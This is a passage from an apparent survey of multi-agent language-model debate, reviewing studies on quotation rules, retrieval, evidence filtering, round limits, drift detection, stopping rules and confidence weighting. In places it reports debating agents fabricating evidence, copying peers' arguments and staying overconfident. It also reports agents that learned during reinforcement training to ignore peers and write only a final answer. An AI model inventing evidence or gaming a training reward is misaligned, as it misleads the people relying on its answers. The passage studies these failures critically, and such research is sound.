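Chen and colleagues' collaborative debate uses the same kind of exact matching. In each turn, an agent should quote two to four of the task's requirements without repeating earlier quotations. It also states its confidence and names a possible weakness in its own case, which the researchers call self-auditing.

They removed these parts one after another from debates between Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives F2 scores for two of the three error-finding tasks and the average over all three. In the fact verification task, the agents check whether another model correctly judged claims against a supplied text. In the answerability task, they check whether the model correctly judged which questions can be answered. This task depends more on general knowledge.

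| Version | Fact verification | Answerability | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 88.98 | 79.74 | 86.20 |
| No quotation tool | 88.30 | 80.47 | 86.15 |
| No quotation tool or confidence | 86.72 | 82.09 | 86.01 |
| No quotation tool, confidence or self-auditing | 84.05 | 82.80 | 85.58 |

Removing the quotation tool lowered the average by 0.05 points, while the average typically varied by about 1.5 points when the researchers repeated the full debate. The tool therefore had no measurable effect on its own. Removing all three parts lowered the score by 4.9 points on fact verification and raised it by 3.1 on answerability. Rules about evidence may help when there is a text to quote and lower scores when there isn't, but this was a single comparison, and two of the three parts do not concern quotations.

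This result differs from Khan and colleagues' because the judge here could check a claim without the tool. Checked quotations should therefore help most when the moderator cannot read the source or the source is too long to fit in its prompt.

### False evidence that passes the match

Chen and colleagues rated the transcripts and found the fabricated evidence and overconfident claims typical of competitive debate. They also found that agents in consensus-seeking debates copied one another's arguments almost word for word instead of checking them. Collaborative debates had less of all three problems. In a separate check of the disputed cases, competitive debates had the largest share of claims that the material contradicted, and collaborative debates had the largest share that it supported.

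Checking that quotations match the text would catch only some of this. Chen and colleagues count misinterpreting the task's requirements as fake evidence, and an agent can quote a requirement exactly and then misstate what it demands, just as it can quote the sentence about work starting in 1931 as proof of an opening date. The check would also miss repetition, because a copied quotation still matches the text.

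### Letting agents search for evidence

Some systems let the agents find their own sources. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two agents decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. One searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. After each round, each agent can rewrite its search queries in response to the other's answer and search again.

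A language model then checks whether the retrieved documents support what each agent wrote. It splits the response into separate statements and calculates

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements.

The debate ends early only if the agents agree and both responses score above 0.7 for faithfulness and above 0.8 for how directly they address the question. If these conditions aren't met by the last round, a judge decides. The faithfulness threshold is fairly lenient. A response with three supported statements and one unsupported one scores 0.75 and passes, even if the verdict depends on the unsupported statement.

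Jeong and colleagues report improvements of up to 35.5 percent over the competitive debate of Liang and colleagues and up to 5.5 percent over MADKE, a debate system that retrieves documents once, before the discussion. Neither baseline is the same debate without sources. Liang and colleagues' method is also a weak baseline, since it often did worse than a single agent in other studies. The comparison with MADKE suggests that searching again during the debate helps, but the two systems differ in other ways.

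*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes MADAM-RAG, a system that gives each retrieved document to a separate agent. All the agents use the same base model. After each round, another model, called the aggregator, summarises their answers and reasons, and the agents can revise. In one example, the system is asked when Michael Jordan was born. It should report 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name, but reject 1998, a false date given in one document. Because each agent first reads only its own document, the system is less likely to overlook a single page about the professor when several others are about the player.

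With GPT-4o-mini, this system beat the same model answering from memory by 7.5 points on a test of resistance to false documents. On questions with several valid answers, it beat a single prompt containing all the documents by 11.5 points. Again, there is no comparison with the same debate without sources, which would hardly be possible because each agent represents a document. Wang and colleagues did measure the contributions of two parts of the system, using Llama 3.3 70B on the false-document test. Combining the agents' reports with an aggregator added 19 points, more than the 5.3 points added by repeated rounds of discussion.

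The system still had trouble when the numbers of documents for and against an answer were uneven. *Architecture Matters* (2026) uses MADAM-RAG to study planted falsehoods in a setting that should favour it, since one agent in ten has a false document and the other nine have correct ones. The problem is harder when most of the agents have read the falsehood.

### Filtering evidence by quality

Another approach is to keep weak evidence out of the debate. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) describes MACI, a system in which a moderator admits an argument only if it passes two thresholds. The first is a minimum score for evidence, logic and relevance, given by language models from a different family. The second is a minimum similarity between the cited passages and a "target prototype", a list of numbers that represents relevant evidence. To compare them, software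 turns each passage into a similar list that represents its meaning. Both thresholds rise when further debate stops reducing the agents' uncertainty.

MACI was right in 77.8 percent of 1,500 cases in which two agents had to name a disease from a list of symptoms. Without the filter on cited passages, accuracy fell to 72.6 percent, below the 73.9 percent achieved by a majority vote over 20 answers.

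That is a large effect, but the filter only measures similarity to a target, so a false passage about the right disease could score as well as a true one. The appendix section that should explain how to build the target is also empty, which makes the result hard to interpret or reproduce. In a second test, on political bias in news articles, removing the filter moved the average rating from 0.12 to 0.29 points away from the political centre. Chang and Chang count this as a worse result, but a rating close to the centre is wrong if the article is biased.

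The score for arguments has a similar weakness. In an example from the paper, an argument about joint pain gets 0.90 for evidence because it cites an authoritative source, the guidelines of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the example contains no passage from them. Debating agents already give weight to claims of past reliability that they cannot check, and a judge that rewards well-known names would make this problem worse.

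### Naming grounds without checking them

In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) tested something close to a citation rule in a consensus-seeking debate. Three agents answered medical exam questions and debated for one round. The agents had to name a ground for each claim, such as a medical fact or a guideline, but nobody checked whether the grounds were true. They also had to say whether they agreed with specific claims by their peers, and to change their answers only if they saw a more compelling ground or found a mistake of their own.

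Wang and Yang studied agents that agree for incompatible reasons. In their example, three agents correctly recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three mutually exclusive explanations of how it works. After an ordinary debate, agents with the same answer contradicted each other less, but their reasoning had also become less alike, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to. The drop in contradictions is uncertain because about 15 percent of the questions had no majority answer after the debate, so they were not counted. If the researchers assumed the worst about those questions, contradictions were more common than among agents that had answered separately.

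The rule made the agents' reasoning much more alike. It also cut the share of questions without a majority answer after debate from 15.2 to 0.4 percent on one of the two question sets. But accuracy did not improve. It was 2.4 points lower than in ordinary debate on both sets with Qwen2.5-72B, and 6 points lower with Llama 3.3 70B on a sample of 100 questions, though all these differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

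Among the cases the group got right, the researchers also looked at the 50 in each set where the agents' reasoning differed most. The number in which agents cited conflicting facts rose from 2 to 12 on one set and from 1 to 15 on the other. Wang and Yang think the stricter format exposed contradictions that vaguer answers would have hidden. If so, the rule is useful to a moderator, who can look up the conflicting facts. But agents that must name a ground may also invent one. The experiment did not check the grounds, so either explanation could account for the increase.

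None of these studies isolates the effect of a citation rule on wrong consensus. That would require running the same debates with and without the rule and counting how often all the agents gave the same wrong answer. The rule could make wrong consensus more or less common, because a rule that removes invented evidence also gives more authority to errors in real sources.

### Three accurate quotations from one mistaken page

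Suppose a local history page mistakenly says that the bridge "opened to traffic in 1943" instead of 1934 because of a misprint. In round 0, Agents 1 and 3 find the page and quote it. Agent 2 answers 1934 from memory but has no source to cite, so its answer doesn't count under the rule. In round 1, Agent 2 looks up the page, confirms that the quotation is accurate and switches to 1943.

All three citations now pass every check: the cited page exists, it contains the quoted words, and those words support the claim. Bowman's judge might well accept the evidence and give a confident verdict for the wrong year.

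The moderator's three citations all trace back to one source. Suppose pages like this are right 95 percent of the time and agents always repeat what they read. All three agents would then be wrong on 1 question in 20 if they relied on the same page, but on only 1 in 8,000 if they relied on different pages whose errors were independent.

A moderator should therefore count sources rather than agents. A program can easily tell when two citations lead to the same page, but detecting that two pages copied the date from a third is much harder. In that case, even agents with different documents, as in MADAM-RAG, would confirm one another's mistake.

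## Limiting the number of rounds

Limiting the number of rounds gives agents fewer chances to repeat one another's mistakes. It is also the easiest safeguard to add, and it saves money.

A limit on rounds only prevents errors that would have spread in later rounds. If agents copy a wrong answer the first time they read it, even a limit of one round won't stop them. The investment advisers in Okawa's study usually settled on American shares within a round or two, and the judges that Ma and colleagues tested became less consistent in the first round and hardly changed after that.

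### More rounds or more agents

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of ending a debate. Three copies of Llama 3, each with an expert persona, spoke one after another. Under the four voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted. Under the three consensus rules, the debate ended as soon as enough copies in a row had agreed with the current answer.

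The table gives average scores for both families of rules, except for one voting rule that usually failed to produce a decision. The single agent reasoned step by step. Scores are percentages of right answers, except on SQuAD, a reading test scored by how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

| Test | Single agent, 8B | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Single agent, 70B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
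|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD (reasoning) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

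With the small model, consensus led by 2.8 points on average on the knowledge tests, and voting led by 13.2 points on the reasoning tests. Two thirds of voting's lead came from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries on which the small model often failed to follow the prompt unless it voted. With the larger model, which did not have this problem, the average leads shrank to 0.7 points for consensus and 4.4 for voting, and nearly all of voting's lead came from SQuAD. The larger model also scored higher alone than in either kind of debate on four of the six tests.

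The comparison between voting and consensus changes the length of the debate as well as the decision rule. Voting debates lasted 3.38 rounds on average, mostly because the agents could not vote earlier, while consensus debates lasted 1.42. On MMLU, four fifths of the debates that required only a majority consensus ended in the first round. Because the agents spoke in sequence, a first-round consensus may mean little more than that others agreed with the first speaker.

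Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the number of rounds. With three agents, accuracy on StrategyQA drifted slightly downwards as the number of rounds before voting rose from one to ten, although it jumped at the tenth. With three rounds, accuracy drifted slightly upwards as the group grew from one agent to ten. Li and colleagues similarly found that going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4 to 56.6 percent on competition mathematics, while extra rounds brought no steady gain. In legal reasoning with Qwen3-8B, *L-MAD* (2026) reports a gradual loss from extra rounds and a modest gain from extra agents. A larger group also casts more votes, so its gain may come entirely from the voting rather than the discussion.

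Keeping the answers independent for longer helped more. In All-Agents Drafting, every agent writes its own solution before it reads anything, which raised scores by up to 3.3 percent. Collective Improvement also has the agents revise simultaneously in later rounds, so no agent goes first, and it raised scores by up to 7.4 percent. Both methods restore the independent round 0 of Du and colleagues' debates. Any limit on the number of rounds should therefore preserve round 0.

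### Debates that gain from more rounds

Several studies found that longer debates produced better results. In *WISE* (2025), a team of GPT and Claude 3 models solved nearly 55 percent of a set of visual puzzles after the first round and about 65 percent after the third. *The Value of Variance* (2026) reports a gain of 2 to 3 points for every five extra rounds in a mixed team of five agents, though those rounds require 25 more answers. In a pilot with 50 hard science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that accuracy rose along with agreement until about the fourth round and then levelled off.

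The gain from the first round of debate varies widely. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) had agents turn written descriptions of planning problems into mathematical models. On one benchmark, a single round raised accuracy from 54.1 to 79.3 percent. Further rounds continued to raise accuracy on a complex benchmark from industry but could lower it on simpler ones.

Much of this evidence involves teams of different models, and agents that have different information plausibly need more rounds to share it. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in *WISE* also rose with each round when all the agents used the same model.

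Round counts can be misleading to compare. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) counts the independent answers as round 1, so its round 3 includes only two exchanges. In each exchange, agents read the answers of a few randomly chosen peers. Average accuracy was close to its peak from round 2 to round 5, and accuracy after two exchanges was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy after one, three or four. A short fixed limit had the best observed average accuracy and used the least compute, compared with the full debate and two rules that used the agents' answers to decide when to stop.

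### When a debate drifts

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, looked at what happens when nobody stops a debate. Three agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, again with expert personas, spoke in sequence for seven turns and voted on an answer after each one. The researchers scored every answer and recorded

change in turn *r* = score after turn *r* − score after turn *r* − 1.

The sum of these changes is the difference in score between the first answer and the last. A debate has drifted if its answer scores lower than before, and has recovered if the score later climbs back. The table gives percentages for six of the ten tasks.

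| Task | Drifted at some point | Recovered, of those that drifted | Better after turn 7 than turn 1 | Worse after turn 7 than turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 76.3 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 69.9 |
| News summaries | 74.6 | 19.0 | 37.9 | 54.1 |
| Following instructions | 20.8 | 44.7 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 13.1 | 25.9 | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| Algebra problems | 8.4 | 39.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
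| StrategyQA | 6.6 | 18.5 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

Recovery was least common in translation, at 9 percent, and most common on moral questions, at 45 percent. On all ten tasks, debates that ended worse than they began outnumbered those that ended better.

The high drift rates for writing tasks are less alarming than they look, because the score measures similarity to a single reference text and can fall when an agent swaps one good word for another. In one transcript, the agents had already translated a German sentence well but kept arguing over whether to change "statement" to "assertion" or "claim". Drift is rarer on multiple-choice questions, but there it means that the group gave up a correct answer.

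On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by 4.65 points over the seven turns, and about half of the loss came between the first turn and the second. The early harm may have been greater than this, because the second and third agents had already read an answer before giving their own first answers. The starting score therefore already reflected any copying within the first turn.

Eight experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and marked every fault they saw. The most frequent was a lack of progress (35 percent of excerpts), followed by poor feedback (26 percent), a lack of clarity such as overanalysis (25 percent), and failure to follow the task (21 percent). A lack of progress did harm because agents that had already agreed and had nothing left to add tended to propose small changes that made the answer worse. A round limit is well suited to that problem. It does much less about gaps in knowledge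 and errors of logic, each found in 16 percent of the excerpts, since these can appear in the first message.

### Detecting drift instead of stopping early

Becker and colleagues tried to repair long debates rather than shorten them. Their detector, a copy of the agents' model, compares the answers from two successive turns and checks whether the newer one is worse. On MMLU-Pro it caught 57 percent of the drifting turns and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the others. Only 15 percent of the turns it flagged had drifted.

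These figures are consistent with each other because drift is rare. They imply that in every 1,000 turns, about 24 drift, and the detector catches 14 of them and raises 78 false alarms. Its accuracy of 91 percent is less impressive than it sounds, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 98 percent of the time.

After an alarm, the system either repeats the turn or brings in a fourth agent that criticises the discussion, using the experts' list of faults. To test these repairs separately from the detector, Becker and colleagues first used the answer key to decide when to apply them. Of 373 debates, 49 drifted without a repair, about 40 with the critic and about 36 when the turn was repeated. They report a 31 percent success rate for the critic, but these counts give 19 percent for the critic and 27 percent for repeating the turn.

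With the real detector, repeating the turn reduced the accuracy lost over seven turns from 4.65 to 2.59 points. For a weaker model, Qwen2 7B, the critic reduced the loss from 3.66 to 0.08 points. But this only returned accuracy to about its level after the first turn, so stopping there would have given nearly the same result with about a seventh of the turns.

The researchers object that a limit of one turn would also prevent the later improvement seen in 4 to 38 percent of debates. This would be a strong argument if those debates could be identified in advance. Since they can't be, the choice applies to all the debates on a task, and in this experiment more debates got worse than improved every time.

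### Stopping when the verdicts settle

A fixed limit sets the same maximum number of rounds for easy and hard questions. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) calls this wasteful, because agents may agree in round 1 on an easy question and still disagree after round 5 on a hard one. It proposes instead that a model score how closely the agents' positions align after each round, and that a statistical test determine whether to stop. Agents that have converged on a wrong answer would also get a high score.

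Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, watch for change instead of agreement. Seven judges using the same model debate for up to ten rounds. After each round, the method counts how many of the seven are right on each question in a test set, then describes the counts with a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions:

*w* × BB(7, α₁, β₁) + (1 − *w*) × BB(7, α₂, β₂).

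A binomial distribution describes how many judges are right when each has the same fixed probability of being right. The beta-binomial, BB, lets this probability vary between questions, and its parameters α and β determine how the probability is distributed. A mixture of two beta-binomials can represent one group of questions that the judges mostly get right and another that they mostly get wrong, where *w* is the share of questions in the first group. Software searches for the values of *w* and each group's α and β that best fit the counts.

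The fit yields a curve *F*ₜ(*x*), the estimated share of questions on which a judge's chance of being right is at most *x* after round *t*. The method then computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the widest gap between this curve and the previous round's:

*D*ₜ = max |*F*ₜ(*x*) − *F*ₜ₋₁(*x*)| over all *x*.

Suppose a judge is right at most half the time on 40 percent of the questions after one round, and on 34 percent after the next. Then *D* is at least 0.06, and the debate continues. It ends when *D* has been below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds. Requiring the second round guards against stopping because of a temporary drop in *D*, which occurred in one of the tests.

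The method counts correct verdicts, so it needs questions with known answers, and it gives one stopping point for the whole set. It is therefore a way to choose a round limit in advance. To decide when to end a live debate, the software would have to count the votes for each answer instead.

Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the method stopped after two to eight of the ten rounds and lost at most about one point of accuracy. Hu, Tan and colleagues describe it as using fewer rounds, but this is true only in comparison with ten. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, stopping at stability took 5.5 rounds on average over six benchmarks and beat a fixed limit of three rounds by at most 0.6 points, well within the margin of error.

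### Why a stable answer can be wrong

By round 2, either all seven judges were right or none was on most questions in one of the benchmarks. The counts for both groups of questions then stay the same, so the debate looks just as settled when every judge is wrong as when every judge is right. The curve can also stay the same while verdicts change, if as many questions go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

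The clearest failure occurred when Llama 3.1 8B judged whether statements about sport were plausible. The debate met the rule's criterion for stability after seven rounds, when its accuracy was 73.7 percent, but a majority vote of seven judges without debate had scored 81.8 percent. Debate beat the vote in 15 of the 22 comparisons, by at most about four percentage points, but the stability measure does not distinguish those cases from the failures.

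Hu, Tan and colleagues also offer a proof that debate is more accurate than voting and that its accuracy rises with every round. The proof assumes that at least one first answer comes from the right idea and, like Estornell and Liu's model, it counts copied answers as new evidence.

### Three rules on one debate

Suppose five agents discuss the shop question, where the right answer is B, and three of them start with B. The debate could be set to stop after one exchange, when all five agree, or when the vote count has not changed for two rounds in a row.

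| Round | Votes for A | Votes for B | What stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Fixed limit of one round: A |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | Stopping at agreement: A |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Stopping at stability: A |

All three stopping rules produce the wrong answer, because the decisive change happens in round 1, before any of them can end the debate. The fixed limit uses 10 answers and leaves two dissenters. Stopping at agreement uses 20 answers and ends the debate when the last dissenter adopts the wrong answer. Stopping at stability uses 30 answers, and its two extra rounds only confirm that no dissenters remain.

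Suppose instead that after the same first exchange, two of the agents that chose A follow the multiplication. The votes for B go from 2 to 4 in round 2 and to 5 in round 3. Stopping at agreement or stability then gives the right answer, while the fixed limit gives the wrong one. The vote after round 1 is three to two for A in both versions, so the count alone isn't enough to decide which debate should run longer.

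### Choosing a number

When copies of one model debate questions with short answers, the evidence supports a default of at most one exchange. Further rounds seldom raise accuracy much, and in Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates they left three agents equivalent to barely more than one independent voter. Complex problems and teams of different models can justify three or four rounds. Long debates are harder to justify when the judge is a weak model, because Khan and colleagues found that weaker judges did worse with more rounds.

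Even one exchange isn't always worthwhile. If the agents already agree in round 0, the software can skip the debate. It is also best to skip debate where plain voting does just as well, as it often did with copies of one model.

Someone with a few hundred questions with known answers can choose a round limit for a particular task by running the debate once for several rounds and scoring the vote after each, including round 0. Small differences may be due to chance. If the first exchange changes whether the verdict is correct on 40 of 400 questions, it has to correct at least 27 and spoil no more than 13 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That is a gain of 3.5 percentage points, more than many debates achieve. Counting unanimous errors after each round of the same run shows how much dissent each extra round removes.

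## Confidence thresholds

A round limit applies equally to every question, whereas a confidence threshold lets the software hold a debate only when confidence in the first answer is low. During a debate, confidence can also determine how much weight each agent's answer gets. Both uses fail if agents express as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

### Measuring confidence

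The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, say from 0 to 10, along with its answer. Models tend to give high numbers even when they are wrong. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on questions that two small models got right about half the time. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B.

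Software can also read the probability that a model gave to each token as it wrote. This measures how predictable the text is, which is only loosely related to whether it is true. Averaging over the whole response can hide doubt about the answer. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the one that decides the answer has 0.3, the average is still 0.94. Taking the lowest probability within the answer avoids this problem, but a model that has just argued that the two percentages in the shop question cancel out will still give "A" a very high probability, however bad the argument.

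Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, measured confidence by the lowest probability in each of 2,000 responses to competition mathematics problems. Answers were right 50.9 percent of the time when that probability was below 0.5 and 85.5 percent of the time when it was 0.99 or higher, so about one in seven near-certain answers was wrong.

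A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. This had an AUROC of about 0.85 for both of Zhu and colleagues' models. Stated confidence reached only about 0.76, even after they had trained the models to state it more accurately. But repeated answers take more computation, and someone who has already generated them can take a majority vote instead. Agreement is also misleading when the model has a misconception. The model in the shop question gives the wrong answer, A, two times in three, so this method assigns that answer a confidence of 67 percent.

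### Skipping the debate when the first answer looks safe

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) starts with one agent and averages the probabilities of all the tokens in its response to get a confidence score. If the model's probabilities are hidden, the model states its confidence instead. If the score is above a threshold, the answer is final. Otherwise, two more agents answer, all three read one another's answers and confidence scores, and each revises once before a vote. Each question therefore requires either one answer or six.

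To set the threshold, the researchers tried 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. They scored each value on accuracy and on the share of debates it skipped, and penalized values that had accuracy well below the best or that skipped nearly all debates or hardly any. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on StrategyQA when copies of one model chose the answer by a final vote.

| Model | Single agent | Full debate | Conditional debate | Answers per question with conditional debate |
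|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.74 | 70.08 | 71.18 | 2.53 |
| Ministral 8B | 67.69 | 70.74 | 68.12 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.17 | 79.04 | 80.79 | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.35 | 80.35 | 82.53 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.40 | 79.91 | 77.73 | 2.64 |

Conditional debate used 47 to 82 percent fewer answers than a full debate. Its effect on accuracy is much less certain because the test had only 229 questions, so each one changes the score by 0.44 percentage points.

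The result for Llama 3.3 70B can't come from debate alone. An average of 1.07 answers means that only about 3 questions led to a debate, yet conditional debate got 5 more questions right than the single agent. The first answers must have differed between the two runs. The same happened on MuSR, where this model debated about 3 of 756 questions but got about 11 more right.

Eo and colleagues also looked at the answers that changed between right and wrong, using a threshold of 0.9 to get more debates. With Llama 3.3 70B, 87 percent of these changes were corrections in conditional debate, compared with 40 percent in full debates. They report that conditional debate had a higher share of corrections in every configuration, but in their figures for teams of different models the share was lower, at 53 percent compared with 69 percent in full debates.

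### Learning when to debate

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, object that Eo and colleagues tuned the threshold on part of the test data, which requires right answers that nobody has for a new task. The choice of threshold mainly affects the amount of computation. With Llama 3.1 8B, moving the threshold from 0.1 below the chosen value to 0.1 above it raised the number of answers per question from 1.20 to 3.53 and accuracy from 69.87 to 71.62 percent. Fan and colleagues' more basic objection is that wrong answers often had high confidence scores in their tests, sometimes higher than those of right answers.

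Their alternative, iMAD, looks for signs of hesitation in an agent's response. The agent gives an answer with its reasoning, must then argue for a different answer, and states its confidence in each. Software extracts 41 features from the text, such as its readability and the number of hedging words, and a small neural network turns them into a score. If the score is below 0.7, a debate follows. The researchers trained the network on one set of medical research questions and one set of questions about images, so using it on a new task doesn't require that task's correct answers.

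The table compares the methods using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. DOWN is Eo and colleagues' method with a fixed threshold of 0.8, and the full debate is a three-agent version of Liang and colleagues' method. The last three tests include images.

| Questions | Single agent | Full debate | DOWN | iMAD |
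|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6 (653) | 81.9 (4,034) | 79.2 (1,161) | 82.0 (1,300) |
| MMLU | 86.8 (764) | 89.5 (3,348) | 88.3 (901) | 89.2 (1,010) |
| GSM8K | 71.3 (618) | 76.4 (3,446) | 72.6 (812) | 84.8 (1,025) |
| OKVQA | 88.3 (1,945) | 89.8 (7,803) | 88.1 (2,344) | 90.3 (2,601) |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5 (2,245) | 81.0 (8,796) | 78.6 (3,262) | 81.3 (3,489) |
| ScienceQA | 86.0 (1,720) | 89.4 (6,777) | 87.0 (2,519) | 90.8 (2,893) |

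On average, DOWN used 68 percent fewer tokens than full debate and was 2.4 points less accurate. iMAD used 64 percent fewer and was 1.7 points more accurate.

Most of iMAD's lead over full debate comes from GSM8K, where its result looks doubtful. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone scored only 71.3 percent there, but Yoa and colleagues measured 88.4 percent on variants of the same problems. The 512-token limit may have caused some of the errors by cutting off responses. A classifier could spot those errors from surface features without detecting any uncertainty. On the other five tests, iMAD beat full debate by an average of 0.4 points and beat DOWN by an average of 2.5.

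A decision to skip the debate is also weak evidence that an answer is right. On MedQA, iMAD skipped 86.5 percent of the debates, and about 18 percent of the answers it accepted without debate were wrong, compared with 23 percent of all the single agent's answers. Both the single agent and a full debate failed on 11.5 percent of the questions, and iMAD skipped the debate on nearly all of these. Fan and colleagues count those skips as good decisions because a debate would have wasted tokens. That is fair as a measure of token use, but the decision to skip did not distinguish these wrong answers from the right ones.

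### Adding one peer at a time

Yoa and colleagues' system also starts with one agent, the leader. If the leader's answer looks doubtful, the system brings in a critic, then a supporter and, if necessary, an expert, and stops as soon as the leader seems certain. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solved 87.2 percent of 500 competition mathematics problems, using about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote over seven answers scored 86.4 percent with 5,200 tokens, and a full debate scored 74.8 percent with 11,800. With GPT-4.1-mini, a single agent scored 73.0 percent and the other three methods scored within about a point of that, so the system mainly saved tokens.

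One of the method's stated assumptions is that a more uncertain answer is never more likely to be right than a less uncertain one. Another is that when no peer has the right answer, the exchange does not lower the leader's accuracy on average. The second is hard to accept, because agents in other experiments often gave up right answers after reading wrong ones.

### Giving confident agents more weight

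In Choi and colleagues' counting model, each peer answer adds one count, and the average belief in the right answer stays where it started. Zhu and colleagues change only the size of the count, making it equal to the answer's confidence *w*, between 0 and 1. The average belief then rises if right answers tend to come with more confidence than wrong ones.

Take the agent from the earlier example, with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. It reads one answer from a peer that is right 60 percent of the time. Suppose the peer's confidence is 0.9 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. The agent's expected belief becomes

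0.6 × 3.9/5.9 + 0.4 × 3/5.5 = 0.615,

up from 0.6. If the peer is instead overconfident when wrong, with confidence 0.5 when right and 0.9 when wrong, the result is

0.6 × 3.5/5.5 + 0.4 × 3/5.9 = 0.585.

The same peer, with the same accuracy, now makes the agent less accurate. The effect depends on the share of the peer's total confidence that goes to right answers. That share is 73 percent in the first case, above the peer's 60 percent accuracy, and only 45 percent in the second.

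Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes that this share is never smaller than the share of right answers, and is sometimes larger. One step in the proof replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, which isn't valid in general. Even so, the average belief can't fall if more confident answers are always at least as likely to be right as less confident ones, which is close to what Yoa and colleagues assume.

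Since untrained models don't reliably meet this condition, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward right answers and accurate confidence. Some agents learned to ignore their peers and write only a final answer, so they added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". Separately, the researchers tried starting debates with more varied answers, generating ten and keeping the five that differed most. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama.

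The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks. Each debate had five agents and five turns, including the first answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Trained with confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied start, trained without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Varied start, trained with confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

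Debate with trained confidence beat the vote by 1.2 and 2.5 points, while ordinary debate lost to the vote with both models. The last two rows better show the contribution of confidence itself, which was 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The study did not test a vote over the trained models' own answers, and the debate used 25 answers, more than the vote it beat.

### Letting unsure agents abstain

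An agent with very low confidence could get no vote. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends Condorcet's theorem to voters who first learn how reliable they are. Each agent answers practice questions, finds out which answers were right, and uses the results to calculate the probability that it is right more than half the time. It votes on the final question only if that probability exceeds a threshold.

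In Karge's simulations with agents of mixed ability, half the agents are right 75 percent of the time and the other half 35 percent. Each agent first answers 19 practice questions. At a threshold of 0.5, an agent with no prior estimate of its ability votes if it got at least 10 of them right. Nearly all the good agents pass, but only about 9 percent of the bad ones do, so the average accuracy of those who vote is about 72 percent, compared with 55 percent for all agents. If the threshold is too high, good agents also stop voting and the group does worse.

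Karge proves a lower limit on the group's accuracy and shows that accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows. The limit is very cautious. For 50 of these agents, it guarantees only 17 percent accuracy, while a direct calculation gives about 99 percent.

The theorem is less useful for a debate among copies of one model. Copies are equally reliable, so practice can't separate good voters from bad ones. The proof also assumes that agents make errors independently. An agent learns only its average reliability, so a model that is right on 90 percent of practice questions will vote with full confidence even on a question it always gets wrong.

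### Confidence rises on both sides

If debate makes agents' confidence more accurate, those with weak cases should become less sure of winning. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested this with ten models in 60 debates on six policy topics. After each of three speeches, both agents privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to 100 percent.

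The debaters' average confidence that they would win was 72.9 percent after the first speech, 77.7 percent after the second and 83.3 percent after the third. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both agents finished above 75 percent. When copies of one model debated each other, their average confidence rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When the prompt also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, it still rose from 50.0 to 57.1 percent, although none of those debates ended with both sides above 75 percent.

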